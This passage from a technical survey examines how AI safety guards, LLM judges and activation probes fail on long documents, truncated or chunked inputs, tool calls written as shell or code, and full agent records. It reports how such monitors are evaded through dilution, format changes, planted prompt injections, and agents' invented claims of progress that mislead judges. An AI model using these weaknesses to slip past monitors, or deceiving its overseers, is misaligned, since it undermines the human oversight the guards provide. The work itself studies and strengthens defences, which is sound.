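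Llama Guard 3 lost 28 points of recall by 1,024 words, yet She and colleagues found that adding documents caused few additional flips in its verdicts. The position of the harmful text may explain part of the difference. The template used by She and colleagues always put the question at the end, after the word "Question". Chen and colleagues placed the harmful text at five different points, with no label, and found that guards caught harmful prompts more often when that text was at the start or end than when it was in the middle. The gap was 7 points at 256 words and 31 points at 16,384. In replies, guards did best when the harmful text came at the start.

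LLM judges have the same weakness. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three general-purpose models numbered lists of sentences and asked which ones were harmful. When they kept the harmful sentences and added harmless ones, recall fell. The models often estimated the proportion of harmful sentences fairly well but picked the wrong ones. The size of the effect may be different for a judge that gives one verdict on a real document, because these models had to pick out individual sentences from lists that didn't form a coherent text.

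### Averaging away one harmful sentence

For an activation probe, the effect of dilution depends largely on pooling, the rule that combines the token scores into one.

The table compares four pooling rules for an invented probe that gives ordinary tokens a score of −1 and each of the 20 tokens in a harmful sentence a score of 6. The probe flags any text with a pooled score above 0. The rules are applied to three texts: a 100-token message containing the harmful sentence, a 10,000-token document containing the same sentence, and a harmless 10,000-token document in which one token happens to score 5. In the formulas, s is a token's score and a is the weight that an attention probe gives the token, which in this example is 50 for high-scoring tokens and 1 for all others.

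| Pooling rule | Formula | Short harmful message | Long harmful document | Long harmless document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 0.40 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Attention | Σ aⱼsⱼ / Σ aⱼ | 5.48 | −0.36 | −0.97 |
| Highest token | max sⱼ | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Highest 10-token mean | max over t of (sₜ₋₉ + … + sₜ) / 10 | 6 | 6 | −0.40 |

A classifier that averages over tokens can detect a short harmful message but fail to detect a long harmful document. The long document scores almost the same as a harmless one, so lowering the threshold wouldn't help much in practice. Weighting tokens by attention makes the classifier work on longer documents, but it still fails when they are long enough, because every ordinary token keeps some weight and the total grows with length.

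Using the highest token score avoids the dilution problem, but one stray high score is then enough to cause a false alarm, and longer documents are more likely to contain one. Averaging scores over short windows and using the highest average avoids both errors in this example, because a harmful passage produces a run of high scores and a stray token does not.

### Gemini probes on very long prompts

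Kramár and colleagues found the same pattern with real probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them single prompts, with attacks of under 10,000 tokens. They then tested the probes on long coding prompts made by combining a request with whole code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

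All figures in the table are percentages. MultiMax takes the highest token score under each of several learned scoring rules, called heads, and adds up those scores.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
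| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 |
| Attention within 10-token windows, highest window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as LLM judge | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as LLM judge | 11.4 | 55.4 | 0.2 |

The mean probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. Pooling must cause much of this difference. Gemini processes text from left to right, so later text can't change the activations of earlier tokens. When the harmful request comes first, its tokens get the same scores as they would in a short prompt, and the probe misses the request only because it averages those scores with the scores of all the tokens that follow.

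The rules that rely on a single highest-scoring token instead flagged too many harmless prompts. MultiMax with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The windowed attention probe missed few attacks and flagged few harmless prompts, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments.

Training on long prompts also let an ordinary attention probe match the windowed one. But it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, mainly because the activations for long prompts don't fit in the processors' memory. A better pooling rule gave much the same result without the extra cost.

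Miss rates depend heavily on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues set thresholds on separate validation data, using a formula that penalised false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. With an earlier formula that gave misses a fifth of that weight, the windowed probe missed 10.0% of long attacks instead of 3.0%, and a probe designed by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program search, missed 30.3% instead of 4.8%. AlphaEvolve also used long prompts to score its candidates, so its result is weaker evidence on whether training on short prompts is enough.

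A probe that handles long inputs can still miss attacks in other formats. The windowed probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a judge, and 42% of attacks rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for Gemini.

Other developers have adopted similar designs. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced the rule that takes the highest mean over a sliding window. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded more often when the window was much shorter or longer than about 16 tokens. Its classifier smooths scores over the window and gives more weight to high-scoring positions during training. Alfano and colleagues' probe combines a window of recent tokens with a running summary of everything before it, so it can use earlier context without averaging over the whole text.

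### Truncation

Text guards also have a hard limit on input length. She et al. had to exclude Llama Guard 2 from tests with eight or more passages because most of the prompts exceeded its limit. In a deployed system, software may instead cut the text to fit, so the guard classifies only what remains.

When an input is too long for the guard, the way the software truncates it determines which part the guard misses. Suppose a guard accepts 8,000 tokens and a RAG prompt has 12,000, with the user's question at the end. If the software keeps the first 8,000, the guard never receives the question. If the software adds the wrapper first and then truncates the combined string, it may remove the instruction that tells the guard how to answer. Cutting from the front could remove the policy. Shortening the text before adding the wrapper is safer, as is recording which part the guard has not checked.

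A guard may also return a normal-looking verdict on text it can't process properly. In tests by Chen and colleagues, ShieldGemma-9B passed every input of 16,384 words or more, harmful or not. Its outputs were all readable, so a deployer who only checked for errors would have missed the failure.

### Chunking

The usual alternative to truncation is chunking, which means splitting the text into pieces, judging each one and flagging the whole text if any piece is unsafe. This reverses the dilution, because a harmful sentence is a much larger share of a 256-word chunk than of a 32,768-word document. Chen and colleagues tested four chunk sizes on six guards, and the table shows the averages for 32,768-word inputs. The false-positive rate without chunking is calculated from the guards' individual results.

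| Words per chunk | Number of chunks | False-positive rate (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chunking | 1 | about 16 | 40.2 |
| 512 | 64 | 34.9 | 77.5 |
| 256 | 128 | 45.4 | 78.1 |
| 128 | 256 | 57.7 | 77.4 |
| 64 | 512 | 75.5 | 76.1 |

Chunking nearly doubles F1, but that increase overstates the benefit. About 58% of the test texts are unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 73%. F1 also differs little between chunk sizes, while the false-positive rate more than doubles from the largest chunks to the smallest. A deployer who chose by F1 would pick 256-word chunks over 512-word ones, gaining 0.6 points of F1 but raising the false-positive rate by 10 points.

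Splitting the input into 512-word chunks still improves recall. Without chunking, the six guards' recall averaged about 29% at this length. With it, an F1 of 77.5% and a 35% false-positive rate imply a recall of roughly 80%. False alarms could be more common on real documents, because Chen and colleagues had removed every filler passage that any of a group of guards flagged.

Splitting text into very small pieces also removes context that helps a classifier avoid false alarms. When Ghorbanpour and Fraser had Llama 3 judge online comments one sentence at a time, it caught 98% of the toxic ones but flagged 37% of all sentences, although only 11% were toxic.

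Chunking can also hide harm that depends on two distant passages. If one page of a document names a confidential file and another gives a private address to send it to, each chunk may look harmless. Chen and colleagues' full method runs the guard on the complete input first and splits the text only if that verdict is "safe". The chunk size depends on the length of the input. At 32,768 words, the method processes about three times as many tokens as a single check.

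## Tool calls written as JSON, code, shell commands or prose

Guards for AI agents have to classify actions as well as messages and documents. An agent acts by writing text that other software carries out. The developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name and a definition of its arguments. At each step, the language model outputs a tool's name and argument values, the software runs the tool, and the result goes back into the model's context. A guard that checks actions before they run receives the model's output, so the format of its input depends on how the agent writes its calls.

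### Why agents put actions into strings

A typed tool does one job, such as booking a hotel, and its name and argument labels show what a call will do. A generic tool runs whatever code or command the agent writes. Its name is the same for every call, and the whole action is a string inside one argument.

Generic tools make agents more efficient. An agent that writes Python can apply a tool to many inputs with one loop, pass one tool's output straight to another, and use existing software packages, as *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) explains. With JSON, it needs a separate call for each input. Shell commands are also more efficient. In *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), agents with only typed tools used a median of 19,600 tokens per task on tool calls and their results, while agents with only Bash, a command-line shell, used 9,000. Their calls succeeded about equally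 often (93.3% and 92.1%).

Shell commands are common, though not always the majority of tool calls. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers 28.5 million tool calls by coding agents on GitHub, of which 37.4% used the shell and 39.9% were file operations such as viewing and editing. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), Bash made up 59.6% of calls in one setup with Claude Sonnet 5 and 30.2% in one with GPT-5.6 Sol. Shell commands probably account for a larger share of the risk than of the calls, because many of the other calls only read files.

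A generic tool's name gives almost no information about the action, so a guard has to work out what the command string does. Simple permission rules work badly for the same reason. A rule that allows every command starting with "python" allows nearly anything, yet Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had set such a rule.

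### One hotel booking in four forms

The example below shows one harmless booking in the four forms that Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested in *ToolRosetta*.

```
JSON:    Action: reserve_hotel
         Action Input: {"hotel": "Harbour Inn",
                        "start_day": "2026-12-12", "end_day": "2026-12-14"}

Python:  Action: execute_python
         Action Input: {"code": "reserve_hotel(hotel='Harbour Inn',
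                        start_day='2026-12-12', end_day='2026-12-14')"}

Shell:   Action: execute_bash
         Action Input: {"command": "reserve_hotel --hotel 'Harbour Inn'
                        --start_day 2026-12-12 --end_day 2026-12-14"}

Prose:   I will now book a room at Harbour Inn from 2026-12-12 to 2026-12-14.
```

In all four forms, the agent first gives a short reason, called the Thought, such as "The Harbour Inn is within the budget, so I will book it." The hotel and dates are the same in each form, so the correct verdict is also the same.

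### How ToolRosetta isolates the format

The test cases come from TS-Bench, a benchmark of single agent steps. Mou, Xue and colleagues built it in *ToolSafe* (2026) by running agents on existing safety tests and labelling each tool call as safe, controversial or unsafe. Demirkiran and Ernstberger counted controversial calls as unsafe. Their main tests use 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, 352 of them unsafe, and 718 from AgentHarm, 512 of them unsafe. The danger comes from an injected instruction in AgentDojo and from the user's own request in AgentHarm. One AgentHarm step generates a fake picture of two politicians shaking hands.

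This difference greatly affects ordinary guard models, even when the format is unchanged. Mou and colleagues found that, with the original JSON, Llama Guard 3 caught 81% of unsafe steps in AgentHarm but 22% in AgentDojo. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 85% and 2% respectively. Both guards can recognise a malicious request in the agent's history, but they weren't trained to detect that an agent has obeyed a planted instruction.

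Demirkiran and Ernstberger separated format from task by changing only how the agent wrote the action, while keeping the request and history identical. The original label still applied because each Python or shell version had to parse back into the original call.

The Python and shell versions of an action come with an extra tool definition, so the study used a wrapper placebo as well as the placebo that adds a trailing space. The wrapper placebo leaves the action as JSON but adds the definition of execute_python to the tool list. This addition alone raised Llama 4 Maverick's recall on AgentDojo by 3.7 points. For the guard TS-Guard, 19.4% of AgentDojo verdicts flipped in the shell form and 3.8% flipped under the wrapper placebo, so the shell form itself accounts for 15.6 points.

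Writing the prose versions required a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which wrote one sentence per step. Each sentence had to contain every argument value word for word and leave out the tool's name. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered the exact call from 1,745 of 1,921 sentences. Claude reviewed the cases in which a checking model had failed and accepted nearly all of them, with no human check. The labels are therefore slightly less certain for prose than for code.

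### What happened to eleven guards

Demirkiran and Ernstberger report results for eleven guards: five specialised agent guards, five general-purpose models used as LLM judges, and a control version of Gemini that didn't receive the user's request. They also ran GLM 5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, but reported only how noisy those models' verdicts were. The table gives AgentDojo results for all of the eleven guards except the control. The first column of figures shows percentages, and the rest show changes in percentage points from the JSON original.

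| Guard | False positives, JSON | Change, Python | Change, shell | Change in recall, shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16 | +5.1 | +47.1 | +34.9 |
| AgentDoG | 63 | +18.7 | +29.8 | 0.0 |
| ShieldAgent | 40 | +13.4 | +26.8 | +6.2 |
| TS-Guard | 8 | +5.3 | +21.2 | +6.6 |
| StepGuard | 4 | +0.9 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 0.0 | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28 | +0.8 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
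| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 34 | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35 | −0.7 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

When tool calls were written as shell commands, four of the five specialised guards blocked many more harmless actions. AgentDoG blocked about 93% of harmless actions. Safiron flagged about 66% of unsafe steps and 63% of safe ones, so it did hardly better than chance. Writing the calls in Python had a smaller effect on all four guards, from about a tenth of the shell effect for Safiron to nearly two thirds for AgentDoG.

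Three of these guards, AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron, were poor at the task to begin with. They judge whole runs or plans, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger had to adapt them to single steps. The results for these three are good evidence that format can change a guard's verdicts, but they don't show how well the guards do their intended job. TS-Guard and StepGuard already judge single steps, and of these two only TS-Guard was unstable.

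The two frontier models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, barely changed. None of Gemini's AgentDojo verdicts changed in the Python or shell form, and neither model's error rates moved by more than 3.4 points on either benchmark. Nemotron became more accurate on AgentHarm steps in the shell form, because its false-positive rate fell by 5.8 points while its recall stayed about the same. Demirkiran and Ernstberger describe it as becoming more permissive.

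Prose had the smallest effect, with flip rates within about 3 points of the placebo for every guard that could accept it. TS-Guard was the only one of the five specialised guards that could, so the result doesn't cover the other four.

### Stricter or less accurate

TS-Guard caught only slightly more unsafe steps in the shell form. The counts below, calculated from the published rates, show the difference.

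| TS-Guard on AgentDojo | JSON | Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe steps blocked (of 352) | 311 | 334 |
| Safe steps blocked (of 868) | 68 | 252 |
| Share of blocks that were correct | 82% | 57% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.903 | 0.829 |

When tool calls were written as shell commands, TS-Guard blocked 23 more unsafe steps and 184 more safe ones. Its recall rose by 6.6 points, but its false positive rate rose by 21.2, so its balanced accuracy fell by about 7.3 points. Demirkiran and Ernstberger conclude that TS-Guard became worse at separating safe actions from unsafe ones.

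Results on the other benchmarks were similar. On AgentHarm, TS-Guard's false-positive rate rose by 12.6 points with no gain in recall, and the guard dropped from fifth to last among eight. On 4,826 further steps from ASB, its false-positive rate rose by 37.8 points and its recall by 1.5. Unfamiliar tasks can't explain the ASB result, because that benchmark supplied much of TS-Guard's training data.

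A shifted threshold could also explain a fall in balanced accuracy, because a threshold set too low adds false alarms faster than it adds recall, especially when a guard already catches 97% or 98% of unsafe steps, as TS-Guard did on ASB and AgentHarm. Comparing AUC would settle the question, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger don't report it. The distinction makes little difference to a deployer here, because TS-Guard outputs one of three ratings and has no fine-grained threshold to move back.

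### What five specialised guards cannot show

The cause of StepGuard's stability is unclear, because the comparison covers only five guards and no two differ in just one property. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the guard on pairs of safe and unsafe actions in the same context, which may have taught it to rely on what an action does. But StepGuard also differs from TS-Guard in size (4 billion parameters against 7.6 billion), training method and input format. Retraining one guard with and without the paired actions would be a much better test of whether the pairing matters.

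It is also unclear which part of the shell form causes the errors. The wrapper placebo only adds an unused tool to the list, whereas the shell form changes the action's name to execute_bash and its arguments to shell syntax at the same time. A guard may have learned to treat any Bash call as dangerous, or it may interpret the command poorly. The Python form's smaller effect suggests that moving an action into a generic tool isn't the whole explanation, but separating the effect of the name from that of the syntax would require testing a JSON call inside execute_bash.

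The study also tests only one style of each form and runs each guard only once. Its shell commands are typed calls rewritten as strings, so they use invented programs such as "reserve_hotel". Real agents mostly run familiar programs such as git and curl, often several in one line. Guards could do better on real commands because the programs are familiar, or worse because the commands are more complicated.

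### The agent's stated reason

A guard's verdict may also depend on what the agent writes about an action. To test this, Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the agent's Thought and left the JSON call unchanged. This removes content as well as changing the format, but the action and its label stay the same.

The effect depended on the guard. On AgentDojo, StepGuard's flip rate didn't change relative to the placebo, while AgentDoG's rose by 12.5 points. Removing the Thought lowered Claude's false-positive rate by 3.2 points at about the same recall. Demirkiran and Ernstberger point out that the Thought in these steps repeats the injected instruction, which could make a harmless action look suspicious. But removing it raised false positives by 3.6 to 11.9 points for Llama, Nemotron and AgentDoG. An agent's explanation can therefore make a harmless action look either safer or more dangerous.

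On AgentHarm, removing the Thought lowered recall by 4.4 points (95% interval 0.9 to 8.4) for the control version of Gemini, which did not receive the user's request. Removing it caused no loss when Gemini did receive the request, so the Thought seems to supply the user's intent when the request is missing. Demirkiran and Ernstberger describe the Thought as guards' source of intent in general, which is too strong a conclusion from one model on one benchmark. Their description also can't explain the specialised guards' errors in the shell form, where the Thought was still present.

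*Gaming the Judge* (2026) gives stronger evidence, from a different task, that an agent's words can mislead a judge. It tested nine models that decide whether a web agent has completed its task. In 800 runs, it rewrote the agent's reasoning and kept the actions and screenshots fixed. Invented claims of progress raised the rate at which GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V accepted failed runs by 20 to 30 percentage points. A more confident style, with no new claims, raised it by 5 to 10 points. Warning GPT-4o not to trust the reasoning cut the increase from 27 points to 18. These judges assessed success, not safety, but a safety judge that receives the agent's reasoning could have the same weakness.

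Developers of coding agents differ in how much text they give their safety classifiers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the tool outputs. Including them lowered its performance on a test of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. The reviewer in OpenAI's *Auto-review* does receive tool outputs and the messages that the agent shows the user, though not its hidden reasoning. Anthropic's test doesn't show whether OpenAI's reviewer would also do better with less text. A comparison of the two products, which Anthropic commissioned and reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), doesn't settle that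 either. No prompt-injection attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But even with neither reviewer in place, attacks succeeded far less often against the Claude models (0.09%) than against GPT-5.6 Sol (19.03%).

### Restoring the original call

A parser of about forty lines can convert ToolRosetta's Python and shell strings back into the original JSON calls before the guard receives them. The guard then gets the same input as in the JSON version, so its verdict must be the same apart from run-to-run noise. This removes the whole shift of 21 to 47 points, but only because Demirkiran and Ernstberger created the strings by a reversible process.

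Real code is often not reversible in this way. Suppose an agent writes:

```
for hotel in open("hotels.txt"):
    reserve_hotel(hotel=hotel.strip(), start_day=day, end_day=day_after)
```

The parser can't turn this into one JSON call, because the number of bookings depends on a file and the dates depend on earlier code. A shell command might also download a script and run it, so the text of the command doesn't contain the action. Such a parser can't convert prose either.

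Anthropic handles the wider problem with instructions in its classifier's prompt rather than a parser. The classifier is instructed to judge an action's real effect, which includes evaluating any script the agent writes and then runs, and to treat a chain of commands as one action. Even the full command may not be enough to determine the effect. A command that resets a code repository is destructive only if there is unsaved work, so Anthropic later began giving the classifier the repository's current status.

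In Anthropic's evaluation before that change, the full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless real tool calls. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised, and 17% of 52 real actions that went too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. This suggests that misjudging the user's permission was a bigger problem than misreading the command, although Anthropic didn't test the same actions in different formats.

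### Programs as content

Source code can also reach a guard as content, for example when a user pastes a program into a chat or a model writes one in its reply. The guard then judges the program's text instead of deciding whether an agent may run it. There is very little evidence on how the format affects these verdicts.

The lowest detection rates come from *Scam2Prompt* (2025), which collected programs that seven language models had written in response to ordinary developer requests. Each program contained a web address that scam-detection services listed as malicious. NVIDIA's Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 caught 8 of 3,441 programs, even though the policy in its prompt included a category for scam websites. In a second test, Llama Guard 3 caught 8.4% of 3,452 programs and OpenAI's moderation service caught none. Llama Guard 3 caught 15.0% when it also received the developer's request.

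These figures are weak evidence about the effect of format. The programs look like normal code, and a guard can't recognise a scam address unless it has learned the address or can look it up. It might also miss the address in an ordinary sentence, but the study didn't include a prose version. Llama Guard 3 also flagged 6.4% of the developers' requests, so some of its flags on the programs may have been unrelated to the address.

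The benchmark by Kang and colleagues shows a similar weakness in more guards: all 19 had a lower F1 on code generation than on cybersecurity, and the best code generation score was only 64.0. But the two areas cover different harms, and the code examples are statements, requests and conversations about problems such as insecure or biased programs. The guards may therefore have scored low because the policy was unfamiliar rather than because they have difficulty with source code.

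None of these studies compared guards' verdicts on the same harmful instructions written as a paragraph and as comments in a working program. ToolRosetta's Python form comes closest, but each of its programs is a single function call, and its guards judged whether to allow an action. Its results therefore can't show whether a guard would notice a dangerous passage in several hundred lines of ordinary code.

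## Tool outputs and full agent records

A guard can check each tool output as it arrives, or judge the whole agent record after the run ends. Both contain material that is rare in chat messages. Tool outputs such as web pages, emails and files contain third-party text, which may include planted instructions. The full record has an environment role as well as a user and an agent, and much of its text is JSON or HTML. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) notes that safety can depend on how requests, tool outputs and actions relate across the run, so a run can be unsafe even if no single message looks harmful.

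In an example from *RePolicy*, a user asks an agent to help a colleague get access to a staging database. The agent reads a configuration file that contains the database password, then emails the password to an outside contractor without asking. The environment returns a notice that the email was delivered. The request and the notice are both ordinary, so to detect the leak, a guard has to connect the file the agent read with the address it emailed.

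### Fitting a record into a chat guard

To judge a whole record with a chat guard, evaluators write an adapter that fits the record into the guard's request and reply slots. *RePolicy* introduces a guard that selects a policy from a library before it judges a record. The paper compares this guard with nine existing ones, using an adapter written for each. The table shows seven of the nine.

| Guard | Where the record goes | Output that counts as unsafe |
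|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | User turns in the request slot, agent and tool turns in the reply slot | Harmful response: yes |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | The same | Unsafe or controversial |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Whole transcript in one user message | Unsafe or controversial |
| Llama Guard 4 | Whole transcript in one user message | "unsafe" on the first line |
| ShieldGemma-9B | Whole transcript in its own template, with a guideline on agent behaviour | Probability of "Yes" at least 0.5 |
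| Granite Guardian 4.1 | Request and reply slots, plus a criterion on agent behaviour | Score of "yes" |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | Labelled user, agent and environment blocks, plus the available tools | "unsafe" in the final tag |

These adapters lose information. WildGuard's adapter puts web pages and emails in the assistant's reply. If a page contains a planted instruction and the agent ignores it, the record is safe, but the reply still includes the attacker's text. The adapter also joins all the user's turns into one request, so the input doesn't show whether the user approved an email before or after the agent sent it.

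The adapter also cuts the middle out of any field that exceeds the length limit. WildGuard can receive up to 29,000 tokens of agent and tool text, but Granite Guardian can receive only 6,500. In a long version of the password example, the cut could remove the step where the agent read the file.

The choice of slot may affect the verdict too. On AgentHazard, one of the test sets, Qwen3Guard-4B had an F1 of 12.6 with the agent's behaviour in the reply slot, while Qwen3Guard-8B had 45.6 with everything in a user message. The set contains 2,653 records, all of them unsafe, so these scores correspond to a recall of about 7% and 30%. But the two guards also differ in size, so we can't tell which difference matters without running both models in both slots.

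### Three kinds of test record

Published benchmarks differ in how much of a run the guard has to judge. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses complete records. TS-Bench (Mou and colleagues) uses single proposed tool calls, each with the history before it. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses records that stop at a step the researchers altered.

ATBench has 1,000 synthetic records, 497 of them unsafe. The records average nine turns and about 4,000 tokens. A language model wrote the user's messages, the agent's actions and the tool outputs. In some records, the danger has a delayed trigger, where an early episode sets up a permission or a piece of data that the agent misuses in a later one. Li and colleagues also generated safe counterparts from the same scenarios, in which the agent refuses, checks first or never encounters the risk. Five reviewers read all 1,000 records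 and changed only five of the safe/unsafe labels.

TS-Bench's evaluation set has 7,188 steps from AgentHarm, AgentDojo and ASB. In an unsafe step, the agent either calls a harmful tool or calls an ordinary tool with risky arguments.

For TraceSafe, Chen and colleagues had five models solve tool-use tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard and kept only the runs without execution errors. They then checked whether each type of risk could plausibly occur at each step. Where it could, a program altered the record and removed everything after that step. A language model wrote some of the inserted text, such as a false argument value, but code made the structural changes, so the exact location of the problem is known. The final set has about 90 records for each of 12 risk types.

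| Group | Risk types |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Instruction planted in a tool's description; instruction planted in a tool's output |
| Privacy | Agent passes personal data, an API key or internal data to a tool that doesn't need it |
| Hallucination | Ambiguous argument; nonexistent tool; invented argument value; unrequested argument; missing type hint |
| Interface problems | Outdated tool; description that contradicts the tool's name or arguments |

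The last two groups contain seven of the 12 risk types, and most of those seven are ordinary software faults. For example, an agent that calls an old version of a payment tool has made a mistake, but the record of it would not count as harmful under most chat policies.

### What the guards caught

The next table gives recall and then the false-positive rate, both in percent, on ATBench and the three parts of TS-Bench. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published scores. "Controversial" steps in TS-Bench again count as unsafe.

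| Guard | ATBench | AgentHarm | ASB | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 4 / 1 | 81 / 18 | 15 / 8 | 22 / 4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0 / 1 | 85 / 31 | 8 / 3 | 2 / 1 |
| TS-Guard | – | 97 / 46 | 94 / 4 | 89 / 7 |
| AgentDoG-4B | 89 / 61 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o as judge | – | 96 / 78 | 60 / 29 | 100 / 62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | 74 / 23 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 87 / 40 | – | – | – |

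On ATBench, the two chat guards labeled nearly every record safe. AgentDoG, a guard trained on agent records, caught most of the unsafe records but also flagged 61% of the safe ones. Its F1 was 71.1, only about 5 points higher than a guard would get by flagging every record. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, 76.7.

TraceSafe tests 13 general-purpose models as LLM judges and seven guards, two of them commercial cloud services. The figures below are the percentages of records flagged in its simplest test, which requires a safe or unsafe verdict without defining the risks. The "other 11" column averages the published results by risk type, because the paper's own average for unsafe records appears to include the harmless ones.

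| Classifier | Personal data leaks | Other 11 risk types | Harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 100.0 | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 67.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 39.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b as judge | 86.5 | 49.6 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-14B as judge | 100.0 | 86.8 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5 mini as judge | 100.0 | 91.4 | 83.0 |

The guards passed most records and the judges flagged most of them, whether or not anything was wrong. Qwen3-14B and GPT-5 mini had high recall here, but they barely distinguished altered records from harmless ones.

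### Whether structured data is the obstacle

Chen and colleagues conclude that guards fail on agent records mainly because they handle structured data poorly. They base this on correlations between models' F1 on TraceSafe and the same models' scores on other tests. The correlation was 0.80 with Data2txt, which tests whether a model can find false statements in text generated from structured data, and 0.63 with a coding benchmark. It was 0.05 with StrongREJECT, which measures how well a model resists jailbreaks.

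These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. If the calculation included all 13 judges, a 95% confidence interval around 0.05 would run from about −0.5 to 0.6, so a sizeable correlation with jailbreak resistance is still possible. StrongREJECT measures whether a model itself gives harmful answers, which is a different skill from recognising harm in another agent's record. TraceSafe's risk types also favour models that are good with structured data. To notice a missing type hint or a nonexistent tool, a model has to compare a call with its definition, which is much like finding an unsupported statement in Data2txt.

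The results by risk type suggest that gaps in the guards' policies could also explain their low scores. Llama Guard 3 flagged every record in which the agent leaked personal data, which falls under its policy's privacy category, but almost none of the records with software faults, which its policy doesn't cover. Both kinds of record have the same JSON structure. Llama Guard may have flagged the leaks simply because the records contained personal details, without following the data from one step to the next, but the JSON didn't stop it from finding those details.

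Changing the question also strongly affected some judges. When Qwen3-14B was given definitions of the risks and asked for a safe or unsafe verdict, it passed 9.6% of harmless records. When it had to choose between "benign" and the four groups of risk, it passed 84.0% of them, and its average score on the altered records was still 83%. The records were the same, so Qwen3-14B must have been able to interpret them well enough. The other Qwen3 models improved similarly, but gpt-oss-120b got worse, passing 41.1% of harmless records instead of 56.7%.

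One result from ATBench is more consistent with a format problem. ShieldAgent, a guard for agents, caught 81.6% of unsafe records overall but none in a small subset with long HTML pages in the tool outputs. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and AgentDoG caught every unsafe record in that subset. ShieldAgent had the same instructions throughout, so a change in instructions can't explain the failure. The cause could be the pages' length, their markup or truncation, but the attacks in this subset may also differ from the others.

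### When "safe" answers a different question

In ATBench, Li and colleagues gave all the models the same records, but ran each guard with its own template where one was available. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard therefore judged only the last message, under their content policies. The general-purpose models received a different template and judged whether the agent took any unsafe action anywhere in the record.

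In one ATBench record, a hidden instruction leads an agent to skip verification and post an unverified summary to Discord, a chat service. If the agent's last message only confirmed the post, "safe" would be a correct answer to the question Llama Guard is given about that message, but ATBench would count that answer as a miss because the record as a whole is unsafe. ATBench's failure types also include wasteful execution and skipped procedural steps, which a content policy doesn't forbid.

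The TS-Bench results support this explanation. Llama Guard 3 did well only on AgentHarm, where it could judge the user's malicious request. If it could not handle tool-call records at all, it would have failed on AgentHarm too. In Fomin's tests, it similarly did best on plain harmful requests.

Benchmarks also define "unsafe" differently. *TRACE*, a paper on compressing long agent records, notes that many tool-safety benchmarks test whether a tool call obeys explicit constraints. Its own labels cover broader evidence of risk, such as a gradual drift from the user's intent.

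Even changing which part of a record a classifier judges can greatly affect its performance. Alfano and colleagues trained two versions of their activation probe on the same agent records, one with a label for each passage and the other with a single label for the whole record. They measured detection with a partial AUC, which covers only false-positive rates up to 10% and is rescaled so that 0.5 is chance. The version trained on passage labels scored 0.900 at picking out harmful user requests, while the version trained on whole-record labels scored 0.641. The whole-record version did slightly better at deciding whether a record contained any harm, scoring 0.958 against 0.947. The records had the same format in both cases, so the gap comes from the labels.

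Some discrepancies between scores are harder to explain. Li and colleagues report an F1 of 0.8 for Qwen3Guard on ATBench, while *RePolicy* reports 58.3 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 66.8 for the 8-billion one. RePolicy's adapters probably explain part of the difference, because they have the guard judge the agent's whole behaviour instead of its last message. But GPT-5.4's F1 also differs between the papers, at 76.7 in one and 96.8 in the other, although it needs no chat-guard adapter. The prompts or the version of the data may also have differed.

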